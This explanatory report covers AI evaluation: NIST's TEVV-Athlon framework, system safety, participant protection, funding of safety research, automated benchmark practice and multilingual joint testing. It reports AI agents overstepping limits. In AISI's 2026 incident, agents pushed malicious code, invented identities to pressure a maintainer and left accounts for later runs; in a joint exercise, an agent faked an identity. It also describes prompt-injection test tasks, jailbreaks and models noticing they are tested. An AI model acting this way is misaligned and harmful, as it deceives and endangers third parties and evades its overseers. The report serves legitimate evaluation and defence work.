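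An organisation uses the framework to put together its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, instead of following a standard list of tests. The assessment is made up of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks". The university news item *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (UMBC, 2026) describes blocks as measurement domains. In the benefits example, the blocks could be accuracy, reliance and error detection. An event could be a session in which staff check practice claims, and a tool could be the experts' marking guide.

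Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. In the first, "articulate and organize", the organisation sets out its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The welfare agency would write down that it wants shorter phone queues without more wrong payments, name the claimants most at risk, and draw the harm chain.

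In the second stage, "define and construct", the agency would decide what to measure and how. It would define a wrong answer (for example, deciding whether an accurate answer that omits a deadline counts as wrong), choose the older chatbot as the comparison and set the 8% threshold. In the third stage, "apply and measure", the agency would run the test questions, have experts mark real conversations from a small field test and give staff the practice claims.

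In the last stage, "synthesize and interrogate", the agency interprets the results together. Before using either figure, it would have to explain why the error rate was 5% on test questions but 15% in conversations. Perhaps people left out their savings and the chatbot didn't ask about them. The agency would also record what it had not tested, such as conversations in other languages.

Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks this last stage may be the most important for people in his field. He has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. The draft warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the agency rewarded its supplier for a low error rate on the 770 questions from Los Angeles, for instance, the supplier could tune the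 chatbot to those questions without improving real conversations. NIST recommends several complementary methods and some testing in the real world.

The drawback of the framework's flexibility is that the organisation doing the evaluation sets the objectives, so an agency that cares mainly about phone queues could complete all four stages while barely looking at lost benefits. NIST describes the purpose of such testing as meeting goals "while minimizing negative impacts", but someone still has to decide which impacts count. The harm chain is a useful addition to the first stage because it begins with the claimant.

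### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Some safety engineers would object to treating the chatbot's error rate as a measure of safety at all. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on safety engineering, as Weidinger and colleagues did for their three layers. In system safety, a branch of that field, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, work instructions and surroundings, while reliability can belong to a single component. Dobbe, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that AI researchers often confuse the two.

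A highly reliable system can still be unsafe. Dobbe's example is facial recognition, which can work perfectly while helping someone with bad intentions marginalise a group of people. The benefits agency could create a similar problem by using accurate conversation records to single out claimants for fraud investigations. The formula would estimate no harm, because the error rate would be zero.

High reliability isn't necessary either. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but real-time measurements can correct them and pilots are trained for sudden changes in weather. Similarly, if better checking cut the share of the benefits chatbot's errors that staff miss from 50% to 10%, a chatbot with a 15% error rate would harm 1,800 people a year, fewer than the 3,000 harmed by the 5% chatbot with the old checks. Testing the model alone would make the 5% chatbot look safer.

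The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay applies similar reasoning to policy. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But the essay attributes the deaths of nearly 1,400 people to a combination of causes, including depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure. Making one component safer may do little about the others. The essay recommends that policymakers begin by mapping all the technical and organisational parts connected to a harm, and that deployers then work backwards from the harms of their own uses.

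This criticism also applies partly to the harm chain. The essay objects to treating risk as flowing down a line of causes from the model, and a formula with four factors does roughly that. In practice the factors influence each other. If the chatbot seems reliable, the agency may cut the time its staff have for checking claims, and they will miss a larger share of errors even as the error rate falls. Evaluators can capture some of this by estimating the factors together under realistic conditions, but these effects may take months to appear.

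The essay also criticises the British and American institutes for concentrating on models, citing their joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which relied mainly on standard benchmarks. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives figures for the wider imbalance that Weidinger and colleagues described: 85.6% of evaluations focus on model capabilities, 5.3% on human interaction and 9.1% on systemic impact. Most evaluators are therefore measuring the error rate in the benefits formula.

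The institutes can reasonably reply that, in practice, they often see a model before anyone knows where it will be used. There is no benefits agency yet, so there are no staff to test and no claimants to follow. The same model may later end up in thousands of products, and fixing a fault before release saves all of those deployers from having to find it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) similarly argues that advanced general-purpose systems pose their own testing problems and need separate guidance. The difficulty is real, though the Forum has an interest in the answer because its member firms build such systems.

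For some harms, the model is also the right place to intervene. The Knight essay itself gives the example of a model that generates a sexual image of a real woman without her consent. Producing the image is already a harm, which the developer is well placed to prevent, although the essay says developers still need outside groups to help define and identify such images. Deliberate misuse is another case, because an attacker won't add the careful human checks that a welfare agency might.

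Tests of the model can also rule out a particular route to harm, because harm can't occur by that route if any necessary step is impossible. Institutes and developers use this logic when they argue that a model is safe in some respect because it is unable to do the dangerous thing, such as giving useful help with a weapon. This argument doesn't require knowing who the users will be, but it holds only if the test brought out everything the model can do. As models grow more capable, the argument can be made for fewer harms.

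Dobbe's argument therefore mainly limits what an institute can conclude from an early test, and is a weaker reason not to run one. The Knight essay also calls model evaluations necessary but insufficient. An institute could reasonably report that a model gave wrong answers to 5% of benefits questions and made more mistakes when users left out facts, but it could not conclude from this that the model is safe for giving benefits advice. It could also sketch harm chains for a few likely uses and publish separate error rates for easy and hard questions, so that a deployer could later add its own figures for claimants and staff.

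Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He suggests that a simpler system that engineers can analyse properly may be the more logical choice in many safety-critical settings. The welfare agency could consider a simpler system without accepting his general claim. Many eligibility rules are fixed, so a form that asks for age, income and savings and then applies the rules might do most of what the agency needs. Such a form belongs among the comparisons, alongside the phone line and the older chatbot.

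## Choosing whom to involve and protecting those the test touches

Most steps in the benefits chatbot's harm chain involve people, so the welfare agency has to recruit people to measure those steps. The same claimant could mark the chatbot's answers as right or wrong, try to trick it, help decide what the evaluation should measure, or use it while researchers record what she does with its advice. These jobs draw on different knowledge, so reporting that 50 claimants took part is of little use without describing what they did.

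### What people can contribute

| Role | What the person adds | What the person can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Research participant | Evidence of behaviour, such as whether claimants follow the chatbot's advice | A verdict on whether the advice was right |
| Domain expert, such as a benefits adviser | A judgement of which answers are wrong and how serious each mistake is | The reaction of someone who doesn't know the rules |
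| Adversarial tester (red teamer) | Faults that ordinary questions would rarely expose | How often ordinary users meet those faults |
| Annotator | Labels on hundreds or thousands of answers | A check on whether the labels cover what matters |
| Member of an affected group | Circumstances and harms the evaluators hadn't thought of | How common a harm is, or the views of everyone in the group |
| Co-designer with a say over the question | A decision about which harms to measure and how much is too much | Distance from the outcome and, often, technical skill |

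Projects use the word "annotator" loosely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reserves it for whoever labels the test material in advance, for example by choosing the correct answer to each benefits question. Judging the system's replies afterwards is a separate job, which a lay person, an expert or another AI model can do. The order of the replies can sway both human and AI judges, so the agency should shuffle them. An AI judge may also favour replies from its own model or a related one.

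Annotators usually have little influence over the evaluation. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) draws on research that treats annotation as participation only when it gives people authority over how to frame the problem. Rating replies on scales that researchers chose wouldn't qualify. If the agency asks claimants to score the chatbot for accuracy and clarity, a claimant who finds the chatbot's questions about her partner humiliating has no scale for recording that, whereas a co-designer could add one.

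*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, finds that companies mostly ask end users to spot problems in existing products and seldom let them shape design or governance. Some companies have begun to consult outside experts, including people who helped draft the EU AI Act.

Even projects meant to be participatory may involve staff more often than the people affected by the decisions. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of how such projects recruit, counts 24 papers that involved people who use a system to make decisions and 14 that involved people subject to those decisions. For the welfare agency, the same pattern would mean consulting caseworkers more often than claimants. Caseworkers are easier to reach because the agency already employs them.

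Evaluators can also involve affected people after the measures have been built. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), researchers built measures that use a language model to analyse how students talk, then involved young people in checking whether the measures were valid. The young people could challenge the measures but hadn't chosen them. This may be the most realistic option for an institute that already has a set of tests.

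Full co-design starts much earlier. *Which Humans?* (2025) argues that designers should begin with the problem and explore solutions with the people affected, even if the best solution doesn't involve AI. Claimants might tell the welfare agency they would prefer a clearer form. The agency could act on that, but an institute with a finished model to test could only pass it on.

### Which people to sample

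The agency also has to decide which claimants to recruit. A representative panel, whose make-up matches the whole population, suits an institute that wants to know how a widely used model affects the public on average. When deciding whether to launch the chatbot, the agency would learn more from likely users, though it has to guess who they'll be. Recruiting only likely users would also miss people who never use the chatbot themselves but whose relatives use it for them.

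The third option is to recruit people at higher risk, such as claimants who would miss a rent payment if their money came late. They can provide the most evidence about serious harm, but the agency can't use their results to estimate how common the harm is among all claimants.

An average over a representative sample can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 3% of claimants have earnings that change weekly, and the chatbot treats everyone's income as a steady monthly salary. Without the chatbot, 20% of claims contain a mistake.

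| Claimants | Share of all claimants | Claims with mistakes, without the chatbot | Claims with mistakes, with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 97% | 20% | 15% |
| Changing income | 3% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 20% | 16% |

If each of the 200,000 consultations leads to one claim, the chatbot reduces the overall number of claims with mistakes from 40,000 to 32,100 a year. Among people with changing incomes, however, the number rises from 1,200 to 3,000.

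A trial with 1,000 representative claimants would probably miss this. If the evaluators gave half of them the chatbot, each half would include about 15 people with changing incomes. Around three would make a mistake without the chatbot and seven or eight with it, which is too few to rule out chance. To get 200 such people in each half, the agency would need a representative sample of more than 13,000.

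Deliberately recruiting 400 people with changing incomes is much cheaper. The evaluators could then measure the 30-point rise to within about 9 points. When calculating the overall average, they would weight this group at its real share of 3%.

But the evaluators can only do this if they know beforehand that changing incomes matter. A claimant with irregular shifts or an experienced caseworker could tell them. Searching the results afterwards is less reliable. If evaluators compare 20 small groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, they should expect about one to look worse off by chance, even if the chatbot harms nobody.

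### Organisations and their terms

An institute can reach many of these people only through organisations. A deployer can offer its staff, its users and its real procedures, but it has already spent money on the tool and may want favourable results. Universities have researchers who know how to run experiments and ethics committees to review those experiments. But universities also want to publish, which can be difficult when the model is secret, and the model may be out of date before a careful study is finished.

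People who avoid officials trust civil society groups such as welfare rights charities. These groups mainly see cases that have gone wrong, so they can describe a harm in detail but may not know how rare it is. Professional bodies can define competent practice, such as what a social worker must check before advising someone to give up a benefit, but they represent their members, who may fear for their jobs. Testing firms can quickly supply trained staff and secure facilities, but they depend on their customers for more work and may not disclose their methods.

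In the United States, NIST runs a consortium, announced in 2023, that brought together more than 280 organisations. Its members include state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. In May 2026 NIST renamed it from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium, broadened its focus to include innovation and adoption, and invited new members.

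Six task groups do the work. One supports annotation for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and another collects views from different sectors on gaps in evaluation methods. The other four deal with draft testing standards, documentation, the use of language models in intelligence analysis, and chemical and biological security.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join, so a claimant can't take part as an individual. Each organisation signs a research agreement that names everyone who will contribute, even informally. NIST screens applicants and selects them on a first-come, first-served basis, which is simple but does nothing to balance the membership between companies that sell AI and people affected by it.

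Members may describe the consortium in public only in the words of the agreement, and NIST has a process for clearing their opinion articles. A company loses little by accepting this, but a charity that relies on public criticism might have to keep quiet about how the consortium handled its concerns.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had partnered with 22 organisations within months of its launch, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, and has since funded outside research. Its first grant scheme was the most socio-technical. In the call for applications, which C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* reproduces, AISI asked researchers to consider a model's effects on people and society as well as its capabilities. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, over 150 external reviewers narrowed more than 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed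 those before AISI chose 20. Each project received up to £200,000.

Several of these projects study organisations and workers. One examines the risks when local governments use AI in decisions, and another develops training on AI risks for union workers. Universities lead or co-lead 17 of the 20 projects. A health technology company leads one on overseeing language models in clinics, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, co-leads one on hazardous industries. No union, patient group or claimants' organisation is among the named leads, though some may take part in the research.

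In March 2025 AISI opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad. AISI's *Grants* page explains that shortlisted applicants refine their proposals with a sponsor inside the institute. This helps them take part in real model testing, but also lets AISI shape their research questions. The fund pays monthly in arrears, with advances only in exceptional cases, so a small charity may be unable to pay its staff while it waits for the money. Universities can usually cover the delay.

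The largest sums go to technical work. The Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems beneficial and under human control, gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries in its first round (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). That is nearly seven times the maximum possible total of the 20 systemic safety grants.

The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which has committed about £5.6 million. Their money pays for research that might not otherwise happen, but it also means that developers help fund work that an institute may later use to judge their models.

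### How much say participants should have

The welfare agency's 8% error threshold is partly a decision about how many people may lose money for the sake of shorter phone queues. Claimants would be the ones losing it, so they have a good case for helping to set the threshold. They may also set it better than the evaluators would, since they know which mistakes they could fix with a phone call and which would make them lose their home.

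Consultation that gives people no power is weaker, because the agency can listen and launch anyway. *Which Humans?* lists spotting harms early and greater acceptance of a technology as benefits of participation. Acceptance is a benefit only if people's advice improved the product. Otherwise, an agency could use a consultation to make a poor chatbot look legitimate.

However, it takes time to recruit people who distrust officials, explain the system to them and settle their disagreements. The American framework's 30-day limit and confidentiality rules leave little room for any of this.

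Scale is another difficulty. The researchers behind the community scorers built a separate evaluator for each community because they doubted that one could serve them all. *Which Humans?* warns that the wish to scale up can conflict with such community-centred work. An institute testing a model with hundreds of millions of users can't consult every group the model might affect.

Organised groups may also take over the panel. Companies, professional bodies and large charities can pay people to attend meetings, while a claimant has to take a day off work. If seats go to whoever turns up, the panel may mostly represent the best-funded groups. The institute could choose some members by lottery from among claimants, pay them for their time and publish every member's interests. These steps don't guarantee a good panel, but they make it harder for organised groups to take over without being noticed.

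Institutes could avoid much of the difficulty with time and secrecy by involving people before a model arrives. A standing panel could choose the harms and thresholds for medical or benefits advice, and the institute could apply them to each new model without showing the panel the model. If the institute later overruled the panel, it could publish its reasons.

The case for shared power is weaker in tests for weapons risks, because attackers could use details of the test and because the people at risk are the general public, not an identifiable group with special knowledge. The case is strongest when a deployer plans to use a system on particular people who can't easily go elsewhere, as is usually true of claimants.

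### Protecting participants

People who take part in an evaluation need protection whether or not they have any say in it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, for example, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's members did not know they were in an experiment. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

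A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the university's ethics committee had called the secret AI experiment on Reddit "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and recommended changes. The committee's decisions were not legally binding. After the outcry, Reddit banned the accounts and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who join a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks.

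Researchers can ask for consent while withholding details, such as the fact that an AI wrote a comment, because people may react differently if they know. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers told participants at the start that they might see persuasive information. The review offices at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt, a category that generally spares low-risk research in the United States from full committee review. The researchers still built a system that alerted them immediately to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could step in.

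AISI uses both internal and external review for its experiments on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) lists approval from ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and from AISI's Research Assurance board, and every participant gave informed consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had approval from Oxford and AISI's board. University review is useful because AISI's board belongs to the organisation that wants the results.

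AI researchers have often been less careful, or at least less open, about such matters. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, found that about 9% of papers at two major AI conferences indicated that the researchers had collected original data from people. Fewer than one in four of those papers confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or payment of participants, though some researchers may have taken these steps without mentioning them.

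The evaluators also need rules for stopping. Participants should be able to leave at any time without losing their payment, and staff should be able to end a conversation that is going badly. The study as a whole also needs a limit on how much harm it can cause before it stops. In a field test with real claims, the welfare agency might stop if the chatbot caused even two people to lose a payment. The agency should write the limit down beforehand and let someone who isn't responsible for the launch date decide whether to stop. Mock claims are safer for early tests because nobody can lose real money.

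Participants may leave with false beliefs they got from the system. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with an AI system about feminism. Afterwards, the researchers disclosed the instructions they had given the system, told participants that language models can provide inaccurate information, and offered further resources on the topic.

A general warning of this kind may not be enough for the benefits chatbot. If the chatbot told a participant the wrong savings limit, the evaluators should give her the right one. They should also send corrections to people who left early and missed the explanation at the end.

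Privacy is harder to protect in conversations than in questionnaires, because people volunteer things nobody asked about. A claimant explaining her rent might mention her debts, her illness and her partner's drinking, though her partner hasn't agreed to share that information. Health Translation Queensland, an Australian health research organisation, says researchers who put participants' data into an outside company's AI system should find out whether the company will keep the data, train models on it, or disclose or sell it without consent. If the answers are unclear, the agency can't honestly promise confidentiality. It could instead run the model on its own computers or give participants invented personal details to use.

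Testers and annotators need similar care. Red teamers may spend days trying to get a system to produce abuse or instructions for violence, and annotators may have to read the results. They should know this before they agree to the work, and be able to refuse particular tasks.

### Protecting people outside the test

Consent forms and corrections only help people the evaluators know about. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, describes a routine exercise on simulated computer networks, in which an agent might have to find protected data. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

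AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The agent also tried to persuade people to run harmful code. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

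Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Although 21% of Mythos 5's runs included such actions, this isn't the model's probability of behaving this way, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The models were also tested with their filters switched off, and the public doesn't get them that way.

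The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because earlier models hadn't clearly needed such instructions. In some runs, a setup mistake made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the limits in runs without it. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

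Like the Reddit users, the maintainer became part of an AI experiment without agreeing to it. AISI hadn't intended this, which makes the usual protections less useful. Nobody could have asked for the maintainer's consent, because nobody knew whom the agent would contact. An ethics committee might never have seen the plan either, since a test on a simulated network formally has no human participants.

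Evaluators can't rely on the model to recognise real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other developers' models.

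AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity after tightening control of internet access, introducing monitoring of evaluations as they run, and reassessing the design of its tests and test environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported these changes. Under the plans in the August report, staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and they check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

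*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government's cyber security agency published on 12 November 2026, advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and to limit its permissions. It also advises them to practise emergency shutdowns and not to rely solely on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards.

Tighter controls have a drawback, because a real attacker would have internet access and a test without it may underestimate the danger. AISI is trying to keep its tests realistic with finer controls over what an agent can reach. AISI describes the July behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover, and the finding was important. But the test put strangers at risk, and an environment with imitation websites and people might have revealed much the same behaviour without involving them.

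AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, what had happened. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. It also planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. Any evaluator whose system can act outside the test should have a similar plan ready. If the benefits chatbot could send emails, for example, a claimant might lose her tenancy because of a wrong message to her landlord. The agency should use dummy addresses until it trusts the system, and know in advance who would call the landlord if a wrong message got through.

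## Automated tests: what they establish and where they stop

The 5% error rate in the benefits example came from an automated test. Much of the institutes' testing is automated, and this is the only kind of testing on which their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published joint guidance. *Best Practice* (July 2026) is written for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses.

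### Running a test, from objective to result

An evaluator first decides what the test is for. Choosing the best of three models for a benefits chatbot requires a different test from finding out whether a model could help a hacker. The evaluator then defines the construct to be measured and records what the definition leaves out. The network also advises measuring the parts of a construct separately. A chatbot might know every benefits rule but never ask a claimant about missing facts, and a single score would hide this.

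Evaluators next choose the test items (individual questions or tasks). The guidance assumes that they will use existing benchmarks, and testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot includes many. Evaluators should read some of the questions themselves. They should also check the difficulty, because if every leading model scores 98%, the benchmark can't show which is better. Another risk is contamination, in which the questions were in a model's training data and so it scores higher than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme with hidden questions, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

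Evaluators then try to draw out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. A model may fail a question because of how it is worded or because the model had too little time to reason, so evaluators try different prompts and settings. How far they go depends on their goal. They need the best performance anyone could get from the model to rule out a dangerous ability, but only the settings the agency will use to predict how well the benefits chatbot will do.

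This tuning can inflate the result if evaluators keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the same questions they use for the reported score. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the items into three sets: two to five items for getting to know the model, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that evaluators don't see until the final run.

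The split can leave too few questions for the final run. If the agency has 500 questions and keeps 120 for that run, it is little better off than with the 100 conversations that were too few to judge its 8% threshold. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. The agency could therefore tune on 100 questions and keep 400 for the final run.

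A program can mark multiple-choice answers. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as a judge and give it a rubric that defines each score. The network tells them to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. But the overall rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose the chatbot gets 40 of 400 questions wrong, and the judge passes 10 of those 40 but marks every other answer correctly. The judge agrees with the human markers on 97.5% of answers, but it reports an error rate of 7.5% instead of 10%. The agency would then launch a chatbot that should have failed the agency's 8% threshold.

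Evaluators also need to check that the test worked. The network recommends doing a small trial run, keeping full records of every run, and reading transcripts, especially of failures. Some models find shortcuts, such as looking up the answers online. A model may also do badly because the company hosting it set it up wrongly, and the average score won't reveal the cause. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. According to its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), manual checks of the raw data were essential for finding invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

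Finally, the result needs a margin of error, which depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. In AI 800-3, published in February 2026 and based on results from 22 models, NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. If the agency wants to measure accuracy only on its own 400 questions, it can ask each one many times and get a nearly exact figure. But if those questions represent everything claimants might ask, repeating them does little to shrink the margin of error.

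### What NIST AI 800-2 adds

The network built its guidance partly on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. By early December, it had not announced a final version.

The two documents overlap on most of the steps above, but the network's guidance does not cover interpreting results, while AI 800-2 has a section on analysing and reporting them. It calls for evaluators to qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that AI 800-2 also identifies measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risks. Worst cases matter for the benefits chatbot because an average error rate gives every mistake the same weight.

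NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated tests cannot meet every objective. It suggests that they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

Once the questions and the marking guide exist, an evaluator can also run the same test on five models, compare the results, and repeat it after each update. The evaluator can discover a chatbot's faults without any claimant having to use it. The low cost also makes it possible to check details that nobody would study with people. In one of the network's joint exercises, South Korea's institute varied a model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its answers. It tried 11 temperatures with five rounds at each and found no significant difference in the agent's behaviour (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations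 Across Domains*).

### Joint tests across languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has used joint exercises to work out how institutes in different countries can test models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, which the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. Singapore then led two larger exercises to test whether models behave safely in different languages.

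In the second exercise, the members tested two models with openly available weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the members translated over 6,000 prompts for the exercise. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and reviewers from the institutes then made their own judgements.

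The third exercise tested AI agents and used two judge models. It dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. The rest were ordinary tasks with a risk that the agent had to notice, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

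| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Task for the models | Answer about 700 prompts | Complete 156 tasks using simulated tools |
| Harms | Privacy violations, intellectual property violations, violent and non-violent crime, jailbreaks | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Languages | Ten | Nine |
| Average share passed by human reviewers | 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other | About 46% for one model, 23% for the other |
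| Disagreement between judge and reviewers | Over 5% in six languages, at most 18.9% | 15–36% with one judge, 23–41% with the other |

In the second exercise, the models were usually slightly less safe in other languages than in English. They did worst on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14 points lower.

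The judge disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

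Human reviewers also found problems with the questions. One prompt in the Cantonese test was meant to invite a breach of copyright in a T.S. Eliot poem, but the Canadian reviewers noted that the copyright had expired in Canada. They also reported that the judge failed to consider regional context.

The human marks also have flaws. Most languages had few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The results came from a single run per language, and both models are now old. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the method than about the safety of today's models.

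In the third exercise, an agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools, so a pass rate of 23% doesn't mean that it behaved dangerously 77% of the time. In English, execution failed in about 30% of the harmless tasks. The score therefore mixed safety with competence, which the network's later guidance warns against.

The judges did worse with agents than with chat answers. Seah and colleagues describe agents that started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed them for partly complying, while some judges passed them because the agents hadn't finished. The judges were generally more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. Disagreement may have risen partly because, in the third exercise, the organisers acted on feedback from the previous round and kept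 the judges' marks off the reviewers' main sheets to avoid influencing the reviewers.

Other studies suggest that a model judge may be good enough to sort answers for human review, but less reliable at scoring how bad each one is. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers, mostly in South Asian languages, that GPT-4o had judged. Agreement averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people more closely when it labelled answers safe or unsafe than when it gave graded scores.

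### From a score to a claim about safety

Suppose a model passes 95% of a safety test. To conclude that it is safe for the public to use, an evaluator has to assume several things that the test didn't measure.

Test items have to resemble what people really ask for. In the third joint exercise, members adapted some of the tasks from tests meant for chatbots, and all the tools were simulated. One imitation of GitHub's search didn't support common search terms, so agents that followed GitHub's real conventions had trouble. Translation caused similar problems in the second exercise, where some prompts mentioned Japanese media figures who might be unfamiliar to people elsewhere. Better questions can fix much of this, but they take more work to write.

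The score also has to reflect the quality that evaluators want to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance says that no existing benchmark was designed to detect the kinds of discrimination that AI can produce in regulated areas such as housing. A model could therefore have a good fairness score and still recommend different neighbourhoods to buyers of different races. Adding more questions to the same benchmark wouldn't reveal this. The network admits that deciding to automate a test can itself lead evaluators to favour qualities that are easy for a machine to score.

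An average score also doesn't show whether a system is consistent. Suppose the benefits chatbot gets 5% of questions wrong. The agency can send those questions to its staff if they are always about self-employment, but not if different questions go wrong each time. Researchers at Princeton University ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, five times on each task, and found that the same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. They also found that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may be more consistent, but evaluators shouldn't infer this from a higher accuracy score.

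Automated tests also depend on the model behaving as it would outside the test. One agent in the third joint exercise created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while remarking that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. In the English-language tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases where one model showed awareness of being tested and five for the other. Suspicion can distort a score in either direction, since a model might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, or fewer because it thinks someone is watching. Evaluators can report the cases where a model mentions a test, but a model may suspect one without saying so. AISI's replay of its July 2026 incident with Mythos 5 showed that this is still a problem with recent models.

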